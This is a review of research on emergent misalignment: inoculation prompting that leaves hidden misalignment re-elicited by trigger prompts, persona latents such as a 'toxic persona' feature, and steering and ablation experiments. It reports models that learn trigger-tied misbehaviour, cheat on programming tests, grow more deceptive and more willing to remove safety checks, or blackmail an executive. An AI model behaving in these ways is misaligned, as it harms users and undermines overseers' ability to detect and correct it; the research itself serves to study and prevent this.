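The sharpest disagreement is about how much misalignment an inoculated model has learned. One researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice with various system prompts, then tested the models without them on 41 questions unrelated to medicine:

| System prompt during training | Misaligned answers |
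|---|---|
| No added prompt | 37.4% |
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant" | 3.6% |
| One of three neutral facts | 14.3% |
| 2,500 paraphrases of the malicious prompt | 16.7% |
| Original model, not fine-tuned | 3.7% |

The neutral facts removed much of the misalignment, but the malicious prompt removed essentially all of it. The researcher then restored the training prompts and asked the eight standard questions, with the original model as a control:

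| Prompt at test time | Model trained with that kind of prompt | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompt | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| Neutral fact | 22.6% | 0.2% |
| Opposite of the neutral fact | 22.9% | 0.0% |

The original model, used as a control, is just as misaligned under the malicious prompt, so the 36.8% is not evidence of hidden misalignment. Training with the neutral facts, however, did create a new trigger. One of these facts was that Iceland has no mosquitoes, and the false statement that it has many worked just as well.

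Five factual statements not in the training data, on subjects such as piano keys and the Sahara, also produced misaligned answers 17% to 25% of the time. The original model gave no misaligned answers when given the same statements. An instruction to use complete sentences had almost no effect, which suggests that any statement of fact could act as the cue, although the researcher tried only one instruction. Ordinary system prompts often state facts, such as the date or what a product does, so adding a neutral sentence to every training example could be more dangerous than adding an openly malicious one.

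The same researcher also looked for a direction inside the models that represents misalignment, using the average difference in activations between the misaligned model and the original. Ablating this direction reduced misalignment from 24.9% to 3.9%, while ablating a random direction reduced it only to 21.1%. The researcher then restored each model's training prompt and subtracted the prompt's normal effect on activations. Along this direction, all three models trained with added prompts lay about halfway between the misaligned model and one trained on good medical advice, with no detectable difference between prompts that asked for misalignment and prompts that didn't.

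The researcher concluded that these models learn misalignment as usual and that removing the prompt switches it off. That seems too strong for the malicious prompt, since restoring it made the model no worse than the original. The direction also measures more than misalignment, since training the original model on good medical advice moved it 61% of the way along that direction towards the misaligned model. Steering was inconclusive because the suppressed models' answers became incoherent before half of them were misaligned.

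Another researcher reached a different conclusion after training models on bad medical advice. Models trained with the nonsense system prompt "[FLAMINGO BURRITO]" behaved almost normally on other subjects without the prompt, but were as misaligned as an ordinary fine-tuned model with it. A model trained with a prompt requesting harmful medical advice showed no significant misalignment, with or without that prompt. Each condition had only one training run.

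Both experiments suggest that a model can learn misalignment and tie it to meaningless text. Their results differ for prompts that request the behaviour, possibly because the requests are worded differently. Riché and Warncke point out that a prompt describing exactly what the training answers do leaves the model with little to learn, so it blocks training instead of making it selective. A request for harmful medical advice comes close to such a description. "Malicious, evil assistant" describes a character who might not give the subtly wrong medical answers in the training data, so the model has more left to learn.

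Results also differ on the narrow behaviour. Tan and colleagues' inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the prompt, whereas the first researcher's inoculated model gave bad medical advice only when the malicious prompt was present. Inoculation can therefore suppress more than the broad misalignment it targets, which matters when the training data also contains something worth learning.

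### Re-elicitation by similar, benign and opposite prompts

The clearest evidence of hidden misalignment comes from prompts under which the original model behaves well. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code with the malicious system prompt. The models gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", and especially when told not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor models trained on secure code did this with these prompts. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, even "You write secure code" produced some misaligned answers.

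Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler persona data with an inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", as the system prompt. They then asked the models their name, keeping the formatting instruction that had triggered the persona in the earlier experiment. With no system prompt, most of the models almost never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the inoculation prompt restored, the inoculated models called themselves Hitler nearly 100% of the time. An instruction with the opposite meaning can have the same effect because it shares words and structure with the original.

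The prompts "When roleplaying, be funny!" and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back. The first had no effect on some models but raised the rate to 90% in others that differed only in their random seeds. An inoculation prompt that mentioned a well-known 20th-century person worked much better, and only very similar prompts brought the persona back. A developer therefore can't predict the triggers from one successful example.

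Riché and colleagues tested prompts more systematically in three set-ups. After inoculation prompting, the unwanted trait returned under negated prompts, prompts with the same grammatical structure, harmless prompts that shared keywords, and prompts about the subject of the training data. The basic inoculation adapter produced no new triggers of these kinds, and an automated search also found none. One reason may be that users can't reattach the adapter by typing a prompt that resembles the inoculation prompt. Adapters with trainable gates preserved more of the wanted trait but also left more triggers.

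### The educational-code control revisited

Re-elicitation also changes how we should interpret the educational control in the insecure-code experiment. Tan and colleagues see the users' stated educational purpose as a form of inoculation, since it also makes the insecure answers unsurprising. Models trained on the educational version still wrote insecure code about as often as those trained on the original.

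Dubiński and colleagues trained seven GPT-4.1 models on the educational data and confirmed that they almost never gave misaligned answers to the plain questions. The researchers then wrapped each question in text about preparing class materials, with a note that the answer was for legitimate purposes only. The average rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1%, excluding answers that contained code. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wrapper.

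The legitimate purpose therefore hid some of the misalignment in GPT-4.1 instead of preventing it. In GPT-4o, the model used in the original experiment, the educational wrapper produced only 0.3% misaligned answers, so the earlier result largely holds for that model. The 7.1% also shows that a cue doesn't have to be a fixed string, because the educational requests in the training data varied in wording.

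### Training on the model's own outputs

The model being trained did not write the insecure-code answers. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, which should already be fairly likely under the training prompt. If the reduced-learning explanation is correct, reinforcement learning should therefore leave less hidden misalignment than training on the insecure-code answers.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models with a system prompt that asked for obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and truthful answers to everything else. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B each produced a set of wrong answers, and the researchers trained both models on both sets under the same prompt. They removed every answer containing a word that began with "a", because training a model on an unfiltered sample of its own output would hardly change it.

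With the inoculation prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 21.6% of the time after training on Qwen's answers, and 11.6% after training on its own. The model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment under benign and opposite versions of the prompt. In a second experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited from training on its own answers, but Qwen3-32B did not. Tests with five sets of training answers showed more conditional misalignment when the model assigned the answers a lower probability. This supports reduced learning as the explanation, but the Qwen3-32B result shows that developers can't rely on training with a model's own answers in every case.

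Reasoning also reduced the effect. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong trivia answers that Qwen3-32B had written after reasoning about the request:

| Training data | Misaligned answers with the inoculation prompt restored |
|---|---|
| Answers written without reasoning | 18.4% |
| Answers written after reasoning, with the reasoning removed | 6.3% |
| Answers together with the reasoning | 3.1% |

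Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning acts as a longer inoculation prompt, because it often explains that the user wants a wrong answer. But most of the reduction also occurred when the training data contained no reasoning text. Those examples still had empty reasoning markers, which may have acted as a cue. Answers written after reasoning may also have differed in other ways. The tests turned reasoning off, so the model trained on full reasoning was also tested in a different format from its training data.

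These results may help explain why inoculation prompting worked well in Anthropic's production training, which used both the model's own outputs and reasoning. MacDiarmid and colleagues also rewrote finished episodes with an inoculation prompt and fine-tuned on them, but this did not prevent misalignment. Their main evaluations did not include the training prompt, so the 75–90% reduction in misalignment they reported from inoculation prompting does not show how much conditional misalignment remained.

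### Predicting triggers from hidden states

The model's activations might identify the triggers even if similar wording does not do so reliably. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tested this in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned each model separately on five kinds of bad advice, with the malicious prompt before every example. In the 7-billion-parameter models, misalignment averaged 1.2% with an empty system prompt and 48.1% with the malicious prompt restored.

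For each test prompt *t*, they recorded the activations **h**(*q*, *t*) at the last token before the model answers question *q*. They compared these with **μ**, the average activations at the same position across the inoculated training examples. The similarity score is

*a*(*t*) = (1/|*Q*|) Σ cos(**h**(*q*, *t*), **μ**), summed over the questions *q* in a set *Q*.

Averaging over questions reduces the influence of their topics. A second version replaces **μ** with **h**(*q*, *p*), the activations for the same question under the inoculation prompt *p*. It gave similar results.

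They then ranked the test prompts by this score and by how often each brought back the suppressed behaviour, using different questions for the two measurements. For comparison, they ranked the prompts by textual similarity to the inoculation prompt, using a separate text-embedding model. They also repeated the experiment with capital letters as the suppressed trait. The rank correlations with the returning behaviour were:

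| Suppressed behaviour | Model size | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The model's representation of a prompt predicted misaligned answers better than the prompt's wording did. This advantage is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Kwon and colleagues chose the layer with the highest observed correlation. Some test prompts also asked directly for bad advice. Such prompts would be close to the malicious prompt in activation space and could produce bad answers even without fine-tuning. Subtracting the original model's misalignment rate for each prompt would show how well this closeness predicts the misalignment that training added.

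Kwon and colleagues note that the result is correlational, so it does not show that similar activations cause the behaviour to return. Patching activations from a run with the inoculation prompt into a run with a harmless prompt could test this.

### Narrowing the trigger with stratified inoculation

One way to reduce accidental triggers is to show the model how to behave without the inoculation prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for this called *stratified inoculation prompting*. Most examples show both a wanted and an unwanted trait and receive the usual inoculation prompt. A small set of clean examples shows only the wanted trait and receives varied prompts that do not ask for the unwanted one, including neutral instructions, unrelated statements and negations of the inoculation prompt.

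In the main experiments, the researchers repeated the clean examples, originally 5% of the training data, until they made up 25% of it. In the linear example, this would lower the weight on the ordinary wrapper and strengthen the link to the inoculation prompt, much as mixing in benign data confined bad advice to its subject. The negations should also teach the model that sharing words with the inoculation prompt is not enough to trigger the trained behaviour.

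Across six combinations of model and traits, stratified inoculation produced less of the unwanted trait than ordinary inoculation when prompts did not request that trait. On average, it also preserved more of the wanted trait. Part of the improvement came from repeating the clean examples, but stratified inoculation still did better than a control that had the same examples and repetitions but used the inoculation prompt on every example. In the three set-ups with harmful advice, it also produced less emergent misalignment.

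The method depends on the clean examples being free of the unwanted trait. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced some of them with answers that showed it, the trait became much more common under ordinary prompts. The opposite error, giving the inoculation prompt to clean examples, did little harm. A developer who is unsure whether an example is clean should therefore give it the inoculation prompt.

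Stratified inoculation narrows the trigger but does not remove it. When Africa and Holmes restored the English prompt after stratified inoculation, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned in the comparisons where the test was informative. To replace the prompt, they trained a new token to represent the unwanted trait while keeping the rest of the model fixed. They then fine-tuned the model with this token as the system prompt and deleted the token before release. With this method, at most 8% of answers were misaligned when the English prompt was used. In Qwen3.6-27B trained on dangerous sports advice, the rate fell from 32% to 0.1%.

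Restoring the deleted token brought the trait back, so the model had learned and kept the behaviour. Controls showed that using a token nobody can type is not enough to contain the trait. When the new token began as a copy of the word "thing" and received no training of its own, typing "thing" restored the trait in Qwen and Gemma almost as strongly as the token did. With a random token, typing the letter "z" restored the trait in Qwen. Even with the trained token, the method failed to contain sycophancy and harassment, and an automated search with access to the model's weights found prompts that restored much of the misalignment in Gemma.

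In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) had less success with a special token that they introduced in an earlier stage of training. All three of the related prompts they tried without the token increased misalignment. Negating the inoculation prompt, or replacing the token with English synonyms, often increased it too, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

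Developers can also train against the trigger directly. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes adding the inoculation prompt back after the harmful training and teaching the model to answer as it does without the prompt. Developers must know the trigger to do this. They know the inoculation prompt, but they usually don't know about a cue that entered the training data by accident.

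## Persona features and the spread of misalignment from narrow training

The cues in the last two sections were mostly text that a person could read and edit. Inputs from different domains can also share a less visible cue, the kind of person who seems to be speaking. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Because these characteristics are stable, a model that infers them can predict the speaker's text more accurately. Initial training on text by many people should therefore produce representations of many kinds of speaker, including careless and malicious ones.

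The best-known explanation of emergent misalignment is that narrow harmful training strengthens a character the model already represents, and that this character affects answers in every domain because it is not tied to any one subject.

### Bad answers as evidence about the speaker

A few bad answers in one domain might be enough to change a model's behaviour in others, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model represents two possible advisers, one careful and one reckless, and initially assigns the careful one 99 times the probability of the reckless one. The reckless adviser gives bad answers half the time and the careful one 1% of the time, so each bad answer multiplies the odds of the reckless adviser by 50. After one bad medical answer those odds are 50 to 99, and after two they are about 25 to 1. The model should now assign a probability of about one half to bad advice on cooking,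 even though none of the examples were about cooking.

The same reasoning explains why insecure code written for a security course causes less misalignment. Careful and reckless programmers would both write vulnerable code if a teacher asked for it, so the code is not evidence for either. Fine-tuning could have a similar effect without calculating odds, if making the reckless character more active also makes the training answers more likely.

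Nadaf calls this the *inference account* and contrasts it with an *accumulation account*, in which training changes whatever weights help with the narrow task and some of those weights happen to affect other behaviour. The accounts differ in their predictions. If the inference account is right, the link between domains should exist before the harmful training, and blocking a particular set of directions should prevent the spread. Bad examples from several domains should also be stronger evidence of a generally bad author than the same number from one domain.

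### Traits learned from fictional people

Models can pick up traits from characters who are not AI assistants. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about one person helping another. In 100 of the stories, the helper gave subtly harmful advice after being insulted. As an ordinary assistant, the model later gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time.

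The model was more likely to copy characters who resembled it. In another experiment, when told not to do something, helpful characters began talking about bees and dismissive characters began talking about crows. The fine-tuned assistant mostly adopted the helpful characters' habit, but it adopted the dismissive characters' habit more often when a system prompt made it unhelpful and dismissive.

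Every story appeared as an assistant's answer to a request for a story, so training and testing shared a chat wrapper. The wrapper cannot explain why the model preferred one habit to the other, because the stories about bees and crows all used it. The similarity between the characters is a better explanation, but these experiments measured only behaviour, so they do not identify the feature responsible.

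### How OpenAI searched for the features

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such features by comparing GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning, a method known as model diffing. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, which they had trained on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model as it processed ordinary pretraining text. Its directions therefore came from a model that had received neither chat training nor the bad advice. The search had four steps:

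1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 evaluation questions, and calculate how much the average activity of each latent changed.
2. Rank the latents by how much their activity rose, averaged over nine misaligned models, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original model with each of these at a fixed strength. Keep the 40 that cause the most misalignment, tune the strength for each, and select the ten strongest.
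4. Work out what each of the ten represents from the text that activates it most.

Steps 1 and 2 find correlations, and step 3 tests whether the latents affect behaviour. Step 3 was needed because the latents whose activity rose most did not always have the greatest effect. The latent with the strongest effect ranked tenth by increase in activity, so the team called it latent #10. Subtracting any of the final ten directions from the misaligned models also reduced their misalignment.

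### The toxic persona latent

Latent #10 responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Examples in OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) include a Nazi pilot joking about an air raid and a scheming character in fan fiction. The latent also responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially those that assign the model an unrestrained character. When one such jailbreak is compared with one harmless prompt, the latent is more active on the jailbreak 96% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore named it the "toxic persona" latent.

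Steering the original GPT-4o with this latent made it answer like a comically evil character. Steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction suppressed their misalignment. OpenAI reports that this almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

The other nine latents suggest that more than one character is involved. Several represent sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice and one for sarcastic speech in fiction. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas a latent for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors. The toxic persona latent was the strongest single control they found, but no single latent reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any of the fine-tuned models.

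They also tested why training might strengthen this latent. They steered the original model with it and measured how well the model predicted the fine-tuning answers. Steering reduced the error on every set of bad advice and increased it on almost every set of good advice. This is direct evidence that activating the character helps the model fit the harmful examples even before any weights change, which is a central part of the explanation. It does not show that gradient descent reduces the error mainly by activating the character.

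Versions of o3-mini that were rewarded for wrong answers or insecure code during reinforcement learning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT" in their written reasoning.

### An early warning

The change in the latent's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had chosen the latent using many of the same models. A better test used mixtures of good and bad examples, each containing 6,000 in total. The latent's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the models still gave no misaligned answers. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

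At 5%, the latent may have been detecting a real change that plain questions did not reveal. Dubiński and colleagues' Python-format tests, described earlier, also found misalignment at that level. Nobody has confirmed this explanation by measuring the latent and the format effect in the same model.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating on programming tests. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation, yet the latent was more active than in a control model. Other evaluations showed that the model had become more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks.

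The latent does not detect every kind of bad outcome. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on several sets of human-written text, some models became incoherent and misaligned, but the latent was barely active. Developers would also need to know which latent to monitor. When the researchers ranked latents using only the fine-tuning examples, without questions designed to reveal misalignment, the toxic persona latent came 58th, so an analyst would have had to interpret dozens of others to find it.

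### Realignment with benign examples

A small amount of good data reversed most of the visible misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, and these came from one ambiguous case. Training instead on a similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

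The health result fits the persona explanation, because if the original training had strengthened a general character, evidence against that character from any domain should weaken it. But the reversal was incomplete. After the health training, the toxic persona latent was less active but still above its original level, and the model still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues also found that some other kinds of misbehaviour took much longer to decline.

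### Features of the helpful assistant

Harmful training also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, reports a search of the same sparse autoencoder for latents whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. Steering towards many of them made misaligned models behave well again. Of the ten that worked best, most represent advice, explanations or answers in question-and-answer text, though one responds to sad news.

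The latent that weakened most was also the most effective at reversing misalignment. Restoring its activity brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature. It activates on clear, practical explanations on the web, and most strongly at the end of the marker that opens each assistant message. Its activity there suggests that the chat template and the model's usual character are closely connected, which makes their effects harder to separate.

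Adding a toxic or sarcastic persona latent makes the original model misaligned, but suppressing many of the assistant latents does so only to a limited extent. OpenAI therefore describes the misaligned personas as drivers of misalignment and the assistant features as protection against it. OpenAI also speculates that training a model to adopt any new persona involves suppressing its default one, but this experiment tested only misaligned personas.

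### Steering open models

All of this evidence came from one company's models. Vetter and colleagues applied the method to four open models, training them on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They compared each resulting model with one trained on good advice from the same domain, so that features reflecting only the subject would cancel out. From the 200 features that rose most in each domain, they selected 25 to 39 per model whose descriptions suggested jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation or similar themes.

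About a fifth of the selected features caused misalignment when the researchers steered the aligned models with them. The table gives the highest rate for each model with no more than 10% of answers incoherent:

| Model | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers under steering | Misaligned answers after harmful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 25.4–35.0% |
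| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 16.7–27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 22.9–27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 20.7–26.7% |

The Gemma 3 feature closely resembles OpenAI's toxic persona feature. It responds to attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode, and steering with it made the model call itself a harmful assistant and propose cruel plans. In some of these answers, the model also said that the plans were hypothetical, so the 62% does not measure how often it gave sincere harmful advice.

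Vetter and colleagues also steered each model with 50 features chosen at random from the same group of 200. In the three smaller models, the best rate for a random feature averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features. Most of the selected features did nothing, which lowered their average, but the comparison shows that steering with an arbitrary feature that rose in training is not enough.

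A misaligned model does not always depend on the features that can cause misalignment. Subtracting the strongest features in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably restore good behaviour, but subtracting some others did. Subtracting one feature in Gemma 2 brought misalignment close to 1% in all three domains. Strengthening suppressed features was similarly effective, in line with OpenAI's results for the helpful assistant. For example, strengthening a Llama feature for the assistant's description of its role reduced misalignment after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%.

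### Tracing the features to text about villains

If these features existed before fine-tuning, the models presumably learned them from earlier training text. The training data for the four models is not public, so Vetter and colleagues used one million web documents from an open collection as a substitute. For each of 23 misalignment-causing features, they ranked the documents by how strongly the feature responded on average, then examined the top 1,000.

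Many of these documents were descriptions of villains, often from fan sites, or texts about domination and control. Others shared a tone instead of a subject, such as the mocking commentary on many topics that activated the sarcasm features. The features therefore respond to more than harmful instructions, and a developer who removed only obviously dangerous text from the training data would probably leave much of this material in place.

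When the researchers fine-tuned each model on the top documents for one of its features, the feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases. Training on human-written documents still did not reliably cause misalignment, while training on synthetic questions and answers based on them did. In a control that kept the format the same, synthetic pairs based on the villain-related documents made 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents. Both the content and the format of the examples therefore seem to affect misalignment.

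Vetter and colleagues suggest that the synthetic pairs attach an existing persona to the assistant's role instead of teaching a new one. The ranking cannot prove that these documents created the features, because a feature may respond to text that played no part in forming it. To test whether the documents created the features, researchers would have to add or remove them during pretraining.

### When the characters appear in training

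In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied the same question using 17 versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, saved at different stages of its initial training. They prompted each version to continue text about a character called Alex, who was either harmful or harmless, and took the difference between the average activations for the two. They did the same for sycophancy, rudeness and humour.

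Usable directions appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. Directions from early versions of the model also worked in the finished chat model, so chat training had not replaced them. This is strong evidence that a model can represent an evil character long before anyone trains it as an assistant.

The first usable directions differed substantially from those at the end of pretraining, with a cosine of only about 0.3 between them. A direction that steers a model at both stages may therefore be only part of how the fully pretrained model represents the character. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that traits developed at different speeds. "Evil" emerged early, while humour had barely appeared by the end of pretraining.

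### Finding a persona subspace with identical answers

These studies mostly examined one direction at a time. Nadaf looked for a small group of directions (a subspace) that represents the speaker in several domains. Directions based on good and bad answers can also reflect differences in wording, so Nadaf kept the words the same:

1. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answered a question under a neutral system prompt.
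2. The model then processed that same answer twice, once after a system prompt describing a dangerously reckless writer and once after one describing a careful writer.
3. Nadaf averaged the activations over the answer's tokens and subtracted the careful average from the reckless one.

For question *p* and layer ℓ, the result is

**δ**(*p*, ℓ) = **h̄**⁺(*p*, ℓ) − **h̄**⁻(*p*, ℓ).

Because the answer tokens are identical, this difference in activations reflects how the system prompts describe the speaker rather than the content of the answers, though the prompts also differ in wording and sometimes in length. The difference also does not show that the model would act on the description.

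Nadaf did this for 12 questions and 24 layers in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sport and code), which gave 288 differences per domain. The four directions that best summarised each domain's differences formed its persona subspace. Nadaf built these subspaces before any harmful fine-tuning.

To compare two domains, Nadaf averaged the squared cosines of the four angles between their subspaces:

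overlap = ¼ (cos² θ₁ + cos² θ₂ + cos² θ₃ + cos² θ₄).

The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For random four-dimensional subspaces in this model's 5,120-dimensional activation space, the expected overlap is 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The persona subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, 657 times as high. Overlaps for the six pairs of domains ranged from 0.479 to 0.545, so the result did not depend on one unusually similar pair.

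The factor of 657 makes the result seem more distinctive than it is. Nadaf also built subspaces from contrasts in writing style and in topic, and their overlaps across domains were 0.801 and 0.455. Any consistent contrast between prompts may produce an overlap far above the random level. The overlap between the persona and style directions is a more useful comparison, and it was only 0.182, so the persona subspace is mostly separate from style. The experiments on modular arithmetic showed that an overlap between subspaces does not guarantee that individual directions have the same meaning in both domains, so Nadaf had to test the effects of the persona directions directly.

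### Removing and adding the subspace

For the tests, Nadaf used up to four persona directions at each of three layers. If the columns of *Q* are those directions, removing them from the activations *h* gives

*h* ← *h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*.

Nadaf applied this at every token throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, then turned it off before testing the model. The results below come from several versions of the experiment:

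| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove persona directions during training | 0.0% | 27.7% without removal |
| Remove random directions during training | 27.5% | 27.7% without removal |
| Remove persona directions during two passes through the data | 0.02% | 25.3% without removal |
| Remove persona directions only while the trained model answers | 17.7% | 27.9% without removal |

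The model could use the persona directions again during testing but still gave no misaligned answers, so training without them had left it without the misaligned tendency rather than just hiding it. The result for two passes differs from that of Ustaomeroglu and Qu, who found that misalignment returned at that stage when they penalised changes in selected latents.

The persona directions partly overlap with one that represents the model's usual assistant character, so removing them might have prevented misaligned answers by disrupting that character. Nadaf repeated the experiment after taking out this overlap and again found none.

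In the opposite test, Nadaf added the leading persona direction at each of the three layers to the original model, which had received no harmful training. The strength is a fraction of the typical size of the activations:

| Strength | Persona direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 0.0% |

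At least 98% of the answers remained coherent at these strengths, but fewer than 5% did at 0.50. The highest rate, 45.4%, exceeds the 27.7% produced by fine-tuning.

The two tests together are stronger evidence than either alone, because Nadaf fixed the directions before the harmful training. The injection result is less surprising than the removal result, because the directions come from system prompts about a dangerously reckless writer, and adding them may work much like giving the model such a prompt. The injection result shows that adding the directions can produce misalignment, but not that fine-tuning produces it the same way.

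### Spreading bad data over four domains

The inference account predicts that a fixed amount of bad data does more damage when it is spread over many subjects, because a person who gives bad advice on medicine, money, sport and code is probably careless in general. Nadaf tested this by keeping the amount of bad data at about 230,000 tokens and dividing it among all four domains.

The main measure was the increase in the log-probability each model assigned to a set of prepared misaligned answers. Training on the four-domain mixture produced an increase of 128.2 nats. Nadaf also trained a separate adapter on each domain and added the four weight changes together, which gave 115.6 nats, so joint training added a further 12.6 nats. A benign mixture of the same size produced an increase of 115.2 nats, so most of the increase did not depend on bad advice.

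The extra effect also depends on the measure. When Nadaf included the change in the probability of aligned answers, the mixture scored 9.2 nats below the combined adapters, though still 6.3 nats above the benign mixture. The four-domain model gave misaligned written answers 26.9% of the time, versus an average of 15.4% for the single-domain models, but this difference was not statistically reliable. A model trained only on code and finance reached 41.0%.

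These results give developers no reason to expect that spreading bad data will dilute its effect. The evidence that spreading the data makes the effect worse is much weaker, because it depends on one of the two ways of calculating the change in probability.

### What the removal experiment leaves unsettled

Removing the persona directions during training also eliminated the narrow behaviour, which fell from 90.2% of relevant answers to none. Nadaf notes that the broad and narrow tests use the same alignment score, so anything that makes all the answers good will lower the misalignment measured by both. The intervention may have removed a general tendency to be harmful, or left the model unable to portray a bad character at all. Nadaf did not run the role-playing test that could distinguish these possibilities.

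Blocking changes to the weights along the same persona directions had almost no effect on misalignment. Nadaf removed the part of each gradient that would make two kinds of weight matrix write into the persona subspace. Misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block, and the model still learned the narrow task. The block may have failed because training can change other directions, which later layers then convert into the persona directions. Unlike the experiment on activations, this one trained only those two kinds of matrix, so the two experiments differ in more than what Nadaf blocked.

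Nadaf then tried to repair models after harmful training by editing their weights:

- The first edit tried to remove the misaligned tendency while keeping the ability to portray a bad author. It did not reduce the first more than the second.
- The second subtracted the persona component from the weight changes. That component made up only 0.3% of the total change, and removing it did not selectively reduce misalignment.
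- The third stopped certain matrices from writing into the persona subspace. Adding the persona direction to the activations brought the behaviour back at the same strength as before the edit, and about 97% of the newly measured persona directions lay inside the subspace that Nadaf had tried to clear.

All three edits used the same method to translate activation directions into weight changes. Their failure suggests that this method is wrong, but does not show that every edit after training would fail. Nadaf found a different group of weight directions that harmful training uses much more heavily, but has not tried editing those after training.

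### Tests in other Qwen models

Nadaf's results come from one model and one fine-tuning method. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, examined other Qwen2.5 models. They added a persona direction from one model to another that shared only its initial training. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. In a model trained on openly harmful advice, removing its own persona direction reduced misalignment from 21% to 10%, leaving about half of the effect.

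The persona's role also depended on how the researchers fine-tuned the model. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code, 10.4% of its answers were misaligned with the smallest low-rank adapter, 1.3% with a larger one, and almost none when they trained all the weights. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter cannot easily learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it relies on a persona that already makes such code more likely. Training all the weights on bad medical advice still caused about 22% misalignment, so greater capacity does not always keep the behaviour narrow.

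In their most surprising result, steering a model away from the misaligned persona while training it on bad medical advice raised misalignment from about 24% to 50%. Steering with random directions did not increase it. Unlike removing the persona completely, subtracting a fixed amount of it means the model can learn to compensate by producing more. That extra amount would remain when the researchers stopped subtracting.

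## Single internal features that drive different kinds of behaviour

A persona feature can lead a model trained to give bad medical advice to give bad cooking advice too, but the behaviour is much the same in both domains. Researchers have also found features that affect behaviours with little obvious in common, such as blackmailing an executive and cheating on a programming task.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) lists refusal among the behaviours that models seem to represent as a single direction. That direction can affect refusals on many topics and in more than one language, but these are all the same kind of behaviour. A feature that controlled both refusal and flattery would be more surprising, and harder to find by testing one behaviour at a time.

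### Estimating what each latent contributed

Wang and colleagues began their search for the toxic persona latent by comparing activity before and after harmful training, but a change in activity is an imperfect guide to what drives behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) studied 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the size of the activation difference used to build a steering vector and how well the vector worked.

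*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes an OpenAI method for estimating how much each latent contributed to a model's bad answer. The method needs only one model, provided that it answers the same prompt sometimes well and sometimes badly.

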